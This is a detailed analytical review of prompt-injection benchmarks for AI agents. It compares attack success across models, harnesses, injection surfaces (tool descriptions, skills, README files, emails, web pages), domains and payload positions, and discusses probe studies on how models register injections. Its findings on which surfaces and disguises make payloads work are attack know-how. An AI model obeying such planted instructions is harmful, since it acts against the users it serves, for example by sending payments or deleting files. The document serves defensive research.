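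There are 1,998 indirect attack tasks, 1,878 direct attack tasks and 2,806 tasks with no attack. In an indirect task, the user makes a legitimate request and a third party plants a payload in a tool's description, a skill or the environment. In a direct task, the user is the attacker, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The user writes the prompt and may also tamper with the tools, skills and environment.

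In one indirect task, a user asks an assistant to answer a customer's email, and an attacker uses another email to try to make the assistant send them $2,500 through PayPal. A program then checks the simulated PayPal account and counts the attack as successful only if a payment of exactly that amount to the attacker's address was completed. AgentDojo's checks also inspect simulated accounts, so the two methods differ less than Chen and colleagues suggest when they describe AgentDojo's as relying on the agent's answers or intermediate steps.

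An automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each goal against a surrogate, GPT-5.1 running in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The researchers selected from the successful attacks by hand to balance the attack surfaces, then replayed the selected attacks unchanged against eight other combinations of harness and model.

The ASR against the surrogate is therefore 100% by construction. The rates for the other agents measure transfer, meaning how often an attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 also succeeds against another agent. They don't show how common successful attacks are in practice, or how well an agent would resist attacks developed against it.

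| Harness | Model | Direct ASR (%) | Indirect ASR (%) | Direct minus indirect (points) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 51.0 | 40.0 | 11.0 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 12.1 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 1.7 | 80.8 |
| Google ADK | Gemini-3-Pro | 47.9 | 55.7 | −7.8 | 87.0 |
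| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 28.9 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 86.3 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 38.6 | 35.6 | 3.0 | 78.5 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 83.3 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, Google ADK is Google's toolkit for building agents, and OpenClaw is a personal assistant.

### Do agents trust the user more?

Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones in seven of the eight combinations. Chen and colleagues put the gap at over 20% and suggest that agents in the OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Code and OpenClaw treat user prompts as more trusted than outside content.

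The largest gap in their table is 18.0 percentage points, below the claimed 20, and Claude Code's is only 1.7. Perhaps they meant a relative difference. GPT-5.4's direct rate, for example, is 27.5% higher than its indirect rate. The claim would then hold for five of the seven combinations, but not for Claude Code (7%) or OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 (8%).

The two sets of tasks require different things, so even the larger gaps can't be read as a measure of trust.

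A direct task tests whether the agent will help a malicious user harm someone else. When Chen and colleagues stated the malicious goals in plain words, the attacks' success rate was close to zero. Almost all the agents refused, whereas an agent that simply trusted its user would have obeyed. Direct attacks had to disguise the goal to work, so their success rate largely measures how well an agent recognises a harmful request.

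An indirect task tests whether the agent will act against an innocent user. These tasks add the attacker's goal to the user's own task and generally take more tool calls, so weak agents have more chances to fail before they do any harm. GPT-OSS-120B, which has the largest gap between direct and indirect attacks, completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks. In the workflow domain, it carried out 61.7% of the direct attacks and 7.2% of the indirect ones. That difference probably has more to do with the model's competence than with which instructions it trusts.

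Every attack task also has its own malicious goal, so no direct task has an indirect counterpart with the same goal. Arman and colleagues found that the attacker's goal, in combination with the model, accounted for about a third of the variation in their results. Different goals could easily produce a 10-point gap here.

Later training may also have changed the order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one attack technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Sol against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and reports a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. OpenAI defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which only partly matches Chen and colleagues' malicious users.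 Still, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as their surrogate, and a model trained to resist attacks that beat GPT-5.1 might do much better on their tasks than the models in the table.

### Rates by surface

Chen and colleagues also sorted the attacks by where the payload was. Three of the agents show how much the surface matters:

| Agent | User's prompt (%) | Tool description (%) | Skill (%) | Environment (%) |
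|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 49.3 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 22.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 31.7 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, Google ADK | 48.2 | 63.4 | 83.3 | 26.7 |

Like GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 in the OpenAI Agents SDK has a higher rate for prompts (57.2%) than for tool descriptions (50.1%). GPT-OSS-120B has a higher rate for tool descriptions (56.2%) than for prompts (52.1%), and so does Gemini-3-Pro, by a wider margin. Claude Code's two rates are nearly equal. If agents generally trusted the user over the tool's provider, all five would have a higher rate for prompts, but only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 have a noticeably higher one.

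The overall indirect rate is an average over attack surfaces with very different rates. GPT-5.4 would appear to resist third parties better than malicious users on a benchmark with more environment attacks, and far worse on one made up of skill attacks.

Tool descriptions were more dangerous than the environment for all three agents in the table. Arman and colleagues found the same order for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. In their tests, GPT-5.4 never obeyed a payload in a tool's output, but here it obeyed 22.2% of environment payloads, even though the attacks were developed against a different model. The tasks also differ, but this result is a good reason not to conclude from the earlier tests that GPT-5.4 is immune.

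Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates for environment injections to agents treating such content as more external. That may be right, but the rates are plain ASR, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never read the payload. The researchers have published the full record of every agent's runs, so someone could calculate the conditional ASR.

The table also pools direct and indirect tasks. A malicious user can use a poisoned tool or skill, so the last three columns may not be limited to attacks on innocent users.

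### Skills

The 83.3% figures for skills are the highest in the table, but they may be based on very few tasks. The skill rates of 83.3% and 27.8% equal 15/18 and 5/18, which would fit a set of 18 tasks or a small multiple of 18. With 15 successes in 18, the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 94%. Even the low end of that range is far above GPT-5.4's environment rate. For Claude Code, though, the difference between skills and the environment could easily be due to chance.

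Other benchmarks suggest that success also depends heavily on how the attacker writes the payload. *SkillJect* (2026) tested four models in Claude Code. Explicit malicious instructions in a skill's main file never succeeded, but an automated attack that disguised its purpose succeeded in 43% of cases with Sonnet 4.6, 87% with GPT-5-mini, 95% with MiniMax-M2.1 and 97% with GLM-4.7.

An attack can succeed without disrupting the work the user asked for. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports that, among cases in which the agent fully completed the user's task, attack success rates ranged from 24.2% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to 53.6% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GLM-5.1. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 66 tasks, and in 23 of them (34.8%) it also carried out the attack.

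A payload's position within a skill also affects its success, and the most vulnerable position depends on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) compares payloads in a skill's instructions, its supporting code and its other files. Payloads in code had the highest success rate overall, but GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were most vulnerable to payloads in the instructions. The highest rate for any type of harm was 88.9%, for attacks on software integrity, but it comes from only nine cases, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

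Attack success is also harder to measure for skills, because an agent may load a skill without opening the file that contains the payload. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of 879 attack samples, therefore measures conditional ASR over runs in which the agent engaged with that file. In 192 of the samples, the harm is meant to appear only during a second task, so a judge that stopped after the first task would record those attacks as failures.

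### Combined attacks

An attacker who controls two surfaces can use both. Chen and colleagues report that combined attacks often succeed more than attacks through one surface, and give the example of GPT-5.2, where adding an environment payload to a tool payload raised the rate from 50.1% to 65.6%. The full set of results is less uniform:

| Agent | Tool description alone (%) | Skill and tool (%) | Environment and tool (%) |
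|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 41.7 | 43.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 50.1 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 56.2 | 66.7 | 21.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 31.4 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, Google ADK | 63.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 42.9 | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 21.1 | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 63.8 | 46.7 | 39.6 |

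For six of the eight agents, the rate is higher when instructions are planted in both the tool description and the environment than in the tool description alone, but for three of those six the difference is 3 points or less. The rate is 34.5 points lower for GPT-OSS-120B and 24.2 points lower for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Attacks on GPT-5.4 through both a skill and a tool succeeded less often (43.6%) than attacks through a skill alone (83.3%). The simpler explanation is that the two groups of attacks used different tasks with different goals, though a second payload might make an agent more cautious. Because the tasks differ, the comparison doesn't show how adding a second payload to an existing attack would change its success rate.

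Zhang and colleagues' older data are better evidence that combinations help, because all the attacks were designed to make the agent call an attacker's tool. Their mixed attack used the prompt, a tool's response and poisoned records in the agent's memory. It succeeded 84.30% of the time on average, compared with 72.68% for the prompt alone, and had a higher success rate against 12 of the 13 models. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 60% to 89.25%. The extra surfaces made little difference for models that already followed the injected prompt almost every time.

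### Differences between domains

An agent's overall rate can hide very large differences between kinds of work. The two agents below had the lowest and highest indirect rates among those tested outside OpenClaw:

| Domain | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5: indirect / direct (%) | Google ADK with Gemini-3-Pro: indirect / direct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 35.8 / 44.7 | 65.9 / 54.4 |
| Customer relationship management | 40.6 / 16.7 | 69.9 / 55.6 |
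| Customer service | 23.4 / 27.6 | 75.1 / 40.3 |
| Travel | 11.7 / 3.8 | 84.2 / 52.4 |
| Code | 56.0 / 56.6 | 77.9 / 71.6 |
| Browser | 4.5 / 20.0 | 62.2 / 35.3 |
| Research | 0.0 / 19.7 | 16.2 / 45.4 |
| Operating-system files | 17.6 / 22.6 | 59.5 / 73.5 |
| Windows | 7.7 / 21.7 | 13.9 / 38.8 |
| macOS | 20.4 / 18.3 | 34.6 / 30.4 |
| Finance | 7.1 / 5.5 | 60.0 / 22.0 |
| Legal | 26.6 / 20.0 | 56.3 / 64.0 |
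| Telecom | 49.5 / 23.5 | 54.7 / 24.2 |
| Medical | 51.7 / 75.1 | 49.1 / 62.7 |

Claude Code obeyed 56.0% of indirect attacks in coding tasks and 7.1% in finance. It completed 94.9% of the ordinary finance tasks, so the low rate there isn't explained by an inability to do the work. In research, it completed every ordinary task and obeyed none of the indirect attacks. Its low rate in travel is less reassuring because it completed only 56.7% of the ordinary travel tasks.

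Direct and indirect attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against Claude Code overall, but only because large differences between domains averaged out. Indirect attacks worked much better in customer relationship management and telecom, while direct attacks worked much better in medicine. A call centre deploying Claude Code would therefore have to worry about different attackers than a hospital would.

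The averaging method also affects the results slightly. Claude Code's 25.2% is the unweighted mean of its 14 domain rates, so the 53 indirect macOS tasks count as much as the 222 medical ones. Weighting each domain by its number of tasks gives about 27.6% for indirect attacks and 28.5% for direct ones.

No domain is dangerous for every agent. In coding tasks, 77.9% of indirect attacks succeeded against Gemini-3-Pro, but only 7.9% succeeded against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also in OpenClaw, 9.5% of indirect coding attacks succeeded, compared with 77.9% of direct ones. Research and Windows come closest to being safe from indirect attacks, which succeeded less than 18% of the time against each of the eight agents. Direct attacks succeeded much more often in both domains.

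Some of these differences come from what the attackers want. Chen and colleagues derived each domain's malicious goals from its rules and risks, so finance and medical tasks differ in the attackers' goals as well as the setting. In customer relationship management, agents were most vulnerable to goals such as stealing data, where each step looks like normal work, and most resistant to goals that required them to write something plainly forbidden, such as a fraudulent message. A domain with many goals that can be reached through normal-looking steps will look more dangerous even if its tools and data are no easier to attack.

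### The same model in two harnesses

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in both the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw. Direct attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time in the Agents SDK and 38.6% in OpenClaw, while indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in the Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. The researchers report a combined reduction of about 31%, which appears to be the sum of the two drops in percentage points (20.2 and 11.1). The average drop is 15.7 points, or roughly 30% of the Agents SDK average, which happens to be close to the reported figure.

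The effect on indirect attacks varies by domain:

| Domain | Indirect ASR: OpenAI Agents SDK / OpenClaw (%) | Ordinary tasks completed: OpenAI Agents SDK / OpenClaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 63.1 / 26.1 | 76.4 / 61.0 |
| Operating-system files | 44.3 / 20.0 | 80.0 / 78.6 |
| Code | 79.3 / 65.3 | 93.6 / 91.1 |
| Legal | 66.2 / 65.0 | 85.7 / 90.9 |
| Telecom | 43.3 / 42.3 | 71.8 / 75.5 |
| Medical | 47.2 / 48.2 | 66.3 / 68.4 |

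The evidence that the harness improves security is strongest in the operating-system domain. The success rate of indirect attacks more than halved there, the rate for direct attacks fell from 83.6% to 33.7%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. In workflow tasks, the agent obeyed fewer attacks but also got less done, which may partly explain the drop. The harness made almost no difference to indirect attacks in the legal, telecom and medical domains.

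The automated attacker developed its attacks on the OpenAI Agents SDK, which complicates the comparison between GPT-5.2 in that harness and in OpenClaw. Attacks developed in OpenClaw might have produced a smaller difference, or even one in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues say that harness design plays the dominant role for most of the agents. But GPT-5.2 is the only model in their main results that ran in two harnesses, and changing the model could matter just as much. Within OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 lowered the indirect rate by 17.9 points, more than changing the harness did. It lowered the direct rate by 9.7 points, less than changing the harness did.

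In OpenClaw, 21.1% of tool attacks succeeded with GPT-5.5 and 63.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model must therefore account for much of the difference between OpenClaw's 21.1% and Google ADK's 63.4%, which the paper attributes to OpenClaw's stronger safeguards against outside plugins.

### Refusing too late

Chen and colleagues often saw GPT models in the OpenAI Agents SDK and Gemini-3-Pro in Google ADK make a harmful tool call and then refuse the request. They suspect that these harnesses tend to send tool calls in batches, which gives the model little chance to consider one call's result before the next call runs. Claude Code and OpenClaw make the calls one at a time.

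In the PayPal example, an agent could send the $2,500 and then tell the user that it will not make suspicious payments. A judge that read only this message would record a refusal, but one that checked the account would see the payment. Chen and colleagues do not say how many of the successful attacks ended this way. GPT-5.2's lower rates in OpenClaw fit their explanation, but testing it would require running the same model in the same harness with and without batching.

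## Where in the environment the text sits: files, messages, reviews and web pages

Chen and colleagues reported a single rate per agent for the whole environment, pooling emails, files, web pages and everything else the agent read. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues split the environment into 36 surfaces and planted the same payload on one surface at a time. For one attacker's goal, GPT-5.4 obeyed the payload 86% of the time in a README file and 19% of the time in a source-code file. The researchers call this the trust region effect, because agents appear to trust some regions of their environment more than others.

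### Three testbeds

An agent that answers one question about a calendar reads very little, so a comparison of surfaces needs longer jobs. Guo and colleagues built 30 of them, ten in each of three domains, by joining or extending tasks from existing benchmarks:

- In coding, each job combines two to five tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of programming work done at the command line. The surfaces are 19 files.
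- In tool use, each job strings together six to eight AgentDojo tasks. The 13 surfaces include hotel reviews, calendar entries and the memo line of a bank transfer.
- In office workflow, the jobs run on simulated services from Chen and colleagues' platform. There are four surfaces: a GitHub review comment, a Slack message, a page in the Confluence wiki and a ticket in the Jira issue tracker.

The attacker has seven possible goals in coding, twelve in tool use and five in workflow. The text around the goal stays the same on every surface, and scripts check whether the agent carried the goal out.

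The rates are conditional attack success rates (ASRs), which count only cases where the agent had read the payload. A low rate therefore can't mean that the agent never opened the file. The researchers checked whether an agent had read the payload by searching for its exact text in what the agent's tools had returned.

### GPT-5.4 in a code repository

The table shows conditional ASRs for GPT-5.4 in the coding testbed. The first two columns come from an extra test in which the researchers put the payload at the end of the user's prompt or a tool's description.

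| Attacker's goal | User's prompt (%) | Tool description (%) | README (%) | TODO (%) | Code files (%) | Data files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every project file and save the list | 100 | 100 | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Write code open to SQL injection | 100 | 97 | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a discriminatory selection function | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
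| Plant a destructive command shortcut | 67 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the system's account file | 66 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch a risky web page and obey it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the seven goals | 76 | 81 | 26 | 18 | 6 | 10 |

GPT-5.4 obeyed payloads in the README and TODO files about 2.6 times as often as payloads in code and data files. All of that difference comes from the first two goals. For the other five, it obeyed an average of about 2% of payloads in the README and TODO files and 3% in code and data files. GPT-5.4 wrote the discriminatory function most often when the payload was in source code, and never when it was in the README.

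GPT-5.4 was more likely to carry out requests a programmer might plausibly make when they appeared in the README, but it didn't follow every instruction there. Making a list of files and adding a database function both look like normal project work, and a programmer would expect to find such requests in project documentation.

The user's prompt may have added to the effect. In every coding job, the prompt first asks the agent to get to know the project and skim the relevant files, "including any setup, requirements, or documentation you come across". This request comes close to the implicit delegation that OpenAI's Model Spec allows. An agent whose user had only asked for a bug fix might give the README less weight.

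### The prompt, the tool description and the files side by side

For the first four goals, GPT-5.4 almost always obeyed when the payload was in the user's prompt or the tool description. When the payload was in the README, the rate ranged from 86% down to 0%, depending on the goal.

These rates, unlike Chen and colleagues' direct and indirect rates, all come from the same goals and an innocent user, and only the location of the payload changes. The rates for the prompt still include some ordinary obedience, since a user may well want a list of files. Ordinary obedience is a less plausible explanation for the goals further down the table. GPT-5.4 deleted the system's account file in about two thirds of runs when the instruction was in the prompt or the tool description, and never when it was in a file. Its good record with files therefore doesn't come from recognising that the deletion is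 harmful in itself. Only the last goal in the table failed almost everywhere.

Instructions in the tool description worked at least as well as those in the user's prompt on every goal but one, where they scored three points lower. This comparison is the closest so far to a direct test of how much authority a description has, which the Model Spec leaves open. In this setting, GPT-5.4 treated the description much more like the user's words than like data.

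This result still comes from one model in one domain. Arman and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 resisted payloads in descriptions far better than payloads in outputs, so the order of the columns could differ for another model. The poisoned description also belonged to the tool that runs shell commands, which a coding agent uses constantly. The description of a calendar tool that the agent never calls might have less influence.

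### Office applications and AgentDojo's data

Attacks on GPT-5.4 mostly failed in the workflow testbed. The most successful attack goal was getting the agent to copy a phishing notice into its own Slack summary and Confluence page. This worked in 23% of runs when the payload was in a GitHub comment, 17% in a Slack message, 9% on a Confluence page and never in a Jira ticket. No other goal succeeded in more than 7% of runs on any surface, and attempts to make the agent post database query results to an attacker's channel always failed.

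For tool use, the researchers broke down the results for GPT-4o, a much older model, because GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of the payloads, too few to compare. The columns below show which AgentDojo suite the attacker's goal came from.

| Surface (GPT-4o) | Workspace goals (%) | Slack goals (%) | Banking goals (%) | Travel goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and reviews | 64 | 62 | 55 | 61 |
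| Local files and bank-transfer memos | 48 | 38 | 46 | 43 |
| Calendar entries | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 |
| Emails | 26 | 32 | 36 | 19 |
| Cloud-drive documents | 50 | 25 | 13 | 28 |

Web pages and reviews had the highest rate for every group of goals. This is the reverse of what the Model Spec asks for.

However, the labels are broader than the evidence behind them. The "Emails" category contains a single message, a fake Facebook notification, and GPT-4o might have reacted differently to a note from a colleague. The rate for cloud-drive documents varies from 13% to 50% depending on the goal. One of the workspace goals is to delete a file from the drive, and that instruction may seem less out of place in a document stored there.

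### Position, task length and reading order

Guo and colleagues also moved the payload within each surface:

| Testbed | Model | Start (%) | Middle (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |

They describe the end as consistently more effective. That is fair for tool use, and perhaps for workflow, but in coding the difference of 0.4 points between the start and the end is too small to mean anything. Debenedetti and colleagues also found the end more effective with GPT-4o in 2024. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, found the same effect in a benchmark of 87 long tasks across 28 simulated environments, where payloads in the last fields of a tool's response succeeded more often than those in earlier fields. The usual explanation is recency, since text at the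 end of an output is closest to the point where the model chooses its next action.

The length of the user's task mattered more than position. When a coding job consisted of one Terminal-Bench task, the conditional ASR for GPT-5.4 was 23.8%. It fell to 12.2% for jobs made of two or three tasks and 10.7% for jobs made of four or five. Documentation stayed the weakest kind of file at every length. The researchers don't explain the drop, but a payload may compete with more legitimate instructions in a longer job. Rates from long jobs may therefore understate the risk to an agent that does small ones. File length had no clear effect.

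Studies disagree on whether reading order affects attack success. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on one workflow job with four surfaces, rewording the request so that the agent read them in each of the 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in all. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of runs when the agent read the poisoned surface first and 4.9% when it read it last, with rates of 3.5% and 5.4% for the two middle positions. The 95% intervals overlap. Mou and colleagues found that payloads succeeded more often when the agent read them earlier.

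The first experiment is better controlled because it changes only the order of its four surfaces. Mou and colleagues chose among different places to inject, so an early payload may also have been in a different kind of field. But rates of 3% to 7% in the first experiment would make any effect hard to detect. The same 1,440 runs are also only weak evidence for differences between applications. The rates were 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira, and even the intervals for the highest and lowest, Slack and Jira, just touch.

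Mou and colleagues also varied the format of tool outputs. Payloads succeeded substantially more often in free-form text than in the structured formats JSON and YAML. This offers a second explanation for the coding results. A README is free-form prose, while code and data files have a strict syntax, so some of the apparent trust in documentation could be a reaction to format.

### Ignored or refused

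When an attack fails even though the agent has read the payload, the agent may have refused it openly or simply carried on with the user's task. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures in the tool-use testbed:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.4 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the payload | 66.8 | 81.3 |
| Refused or flagged it | 33.2 | 0.7 |
| Tried to obey and failed | 0.0 | 18.0 |

GPT-5.4 warned the user far more often than GPT-4o did, but it still did not mention two thirds of the payloads. Silence is acceptable under the Model Spec, but it leaves the user unaware that someone has tampered with a shared document, which a less robust agent may read later.

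In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr report that GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting on a payload. This stops the attack, at least until the user replies.

Guo and colleagues conclude that attacks fail more often because the agent ignores them than because a safety mechanism rejects them. A transcript can't fully support that, because an agent might recognise an attack and disregard it without saying so. Anthropic has published an example of such recognition, in which a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed that Claude had registered the manipulation while reading search results with a hidden injection.

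Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked for such recognition in eight open models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on kinds of attack and task absent from its training data.

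Those scores are probably too high. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that the position in the conversation and the lengths of its texts are enough to score 0.91 to 0.98 on this kind of test, without looking inside the model. When they compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run, probes trained in the usual way scored a median of 0.87. The injection therefore does leave a trace inside the model, but a weaker one than the original scores suggest.

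Recognising an injection does not necessarily stop a model from obeying it, either. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In 47% of 634 turns in which the probe had detected an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning and then took no defensive action.

### Eight agents under the same payload

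| Model | Coding (%) | Workflow (%) | Tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |

These ASRs are again conditional, and are averaged over the environmental surfaces. In coding and workflow, Gemini-3.1-Pro followed about two thirds of the payloads it read, while GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 followed almost none. The harness may account for part of the gap, because in those two domains the Claude models ran in Anthropic's own harness and the others ran in OpenAI's. In tool use, all eight models ran in the same harness.

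GPT-5-mini never obeyed a payload in the tool-use testbed, which uses AgentDojo's data, but it obeyed about a fifth of the payloads in the other two testbeds. A test on AgentDojo's data alone would have made it look as safe as Opus 5. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on attacks like those in it.

The weakest surface also differs between agents. In tool use, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to payloads in web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini-3.1-Pro to those in cloud documents and calendar entries. In coding, Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, but code and data files in 77% to 88%. It usually obeyed the payloads it met in documentation, so a poisoned README had a high conditional ASR (the success rate among runs where the agent met the payload) but a very low plain ASR. The conditional rates for documentation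 rest on very few runs.

### Why a fixed payload gives only a lower bound

Real attackers don't have to use the researchers' wording. Write $c_0$ for the fixed payload, $c$ for any payload an attacker might use, and $\ell$ for its location. Then

$$\max_{c}\ \text{ASR}(c, \ell) \ \ge\ \text{ASR}(c_0, \ell)$$

An attacker can always use the fixed attack, $c_0$, so the best available attack succeeds at least as often as $c_0$ does, but the inequality doesn't limit how much more often. The lower bound of 67% for Gemini-3.1-Pro is already alarming. We can infer very little from the 0% bound for Opus 5 about how often a determined attacker would succeed.

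Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against GPT-4o and then tried its attacks on GPT-5.4 without further training. The attacks succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard templates placed in the same locations never succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, but even the low end is far above the fixed payload's 0.3% success rate against GPT-5.4 in tool use. The agent completed as much of the user's work as it did without an attack, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers report no such test on GPT-5.6, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

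Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal. The best attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7% of the time against GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is an average over repeated attempts. For 30% of the pairs, at least one of four independent attempts on GPT-5 worked. The average describes the risk from one malicious email, and the 30% figure is closer to the risk from an attacker who can keep sending them.

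Attacks don't always carry over between models. In the same study, one type of attack developed on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guo and colleagues' attacks did carry over from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. This may be because one company made both models, but the two teams also used different kinds of attack.

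Changing the payload can also reverse a comparison between models. Mou and colleagues tested six kinds of payload, and GPT-5's rate ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% across them. GPT-4.1 looked much weaker than Gemini-3.1-Pro under one kind (70.6% against 23.1%) but stronger under another (30.4% against 63.2%). These rates give partial credit for partly completed attacks, so they aren't comparable with Guo and colleagues' figures, but the reversal doesn't depend on that comparison.

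The ranking of surfaces might change in the same way, though some evidence suggests it would roughly hold. Hofer and colleagues found that Slack and banking were already the weakest AgentDojo suites when the payload was a plain instruction, and that their automated attacks mostly widened the existing differences. But a suite is not the same thing as a surface, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison of README, code and data files with several independent payloads.

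### Is "trust" the right word?

Guo and colleagues measured what agents did. They say that they did not measure any internal notion of trust, and that explaining the effect would require looking inside the models.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models misjudge who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages in the labels for user, tool and other roles, and trained probes to tell from a model's activations which label a passage had. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. In four open models, the probes still put the probability that it was the user's text at 76% to 88%. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest probe scores for user text, and 70%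 when it had the highest.

On this account, an agent that obeys a web page has mistaken part of the page for its user's words, rather than decided that web pages deserve trust. This can't fully explain the trust region effect, because Guo and colleagues' payload had the same style on every surface. But the surrounding text differed. A README is full of directions to the reader and a data file is full of values, so the same sentence might seem more like a user's request in a README than in a data file. Role probes could test this directly, but Ye and colleagues did not compare kinds of file.

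A signal that a probe can read also may not cause the model's behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that small open models carry a readable signal of whether text is an instruction or data. They altered that signal in Qwen-2.5-7B while the model was choosing between two tools. In the earlier layers, the change never affected the choice, even though the signal was already readable there. In later layers, it reversed 82% to 98% of choices. Gupta and Tembey reached a compatible result with five internal signals in two larger open models. Signals trained to detect the presence of an injection were better at identifying failed attacks, while a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's task was better at identifying successful ones.

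Yu and colleagues also estimated internal edits that reduced the success of attacks through one channel, such as tool outputs or stored memory, but these edits transferred poorly to other channels. If a model had a single level of trust that went up for a README and down for a spreadsheet, an edit that lowered it should have worked across all channels. The models in that experiment have at most nine billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. For now, "trust" is best read as shorthand for how often an agent complies, which could depend on the user's request, the file's format, the text around the payload and how well the attacker's goal fits the place where it appears.

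## Poisoned descriptions tested against real MCP servers

Wang and colleagues tested poisoned descriptions using the tool lists of 45 working MCP servers, 353 tools in all, whereas the experiments described so far mostly used simulated services. For each test, they added a malicious tool. Their benchmark, MCPTox, has 1,348 test cases, and they ran it on 20 model settings. On average, the agents carried out the attacker's goal in 36.5% of cases. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the final version came out at the AAAI conference in 2026.

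### Damage from a tool that never runs

An agent reads every tool's description, so an attacker can use one tool's description to plant a rule about how to use another tool. If the agent accepts the rule, it responds to a later, ordinary user request by calling a legitimate tool on the attacker's behalf, without ever running the poisoned tool.

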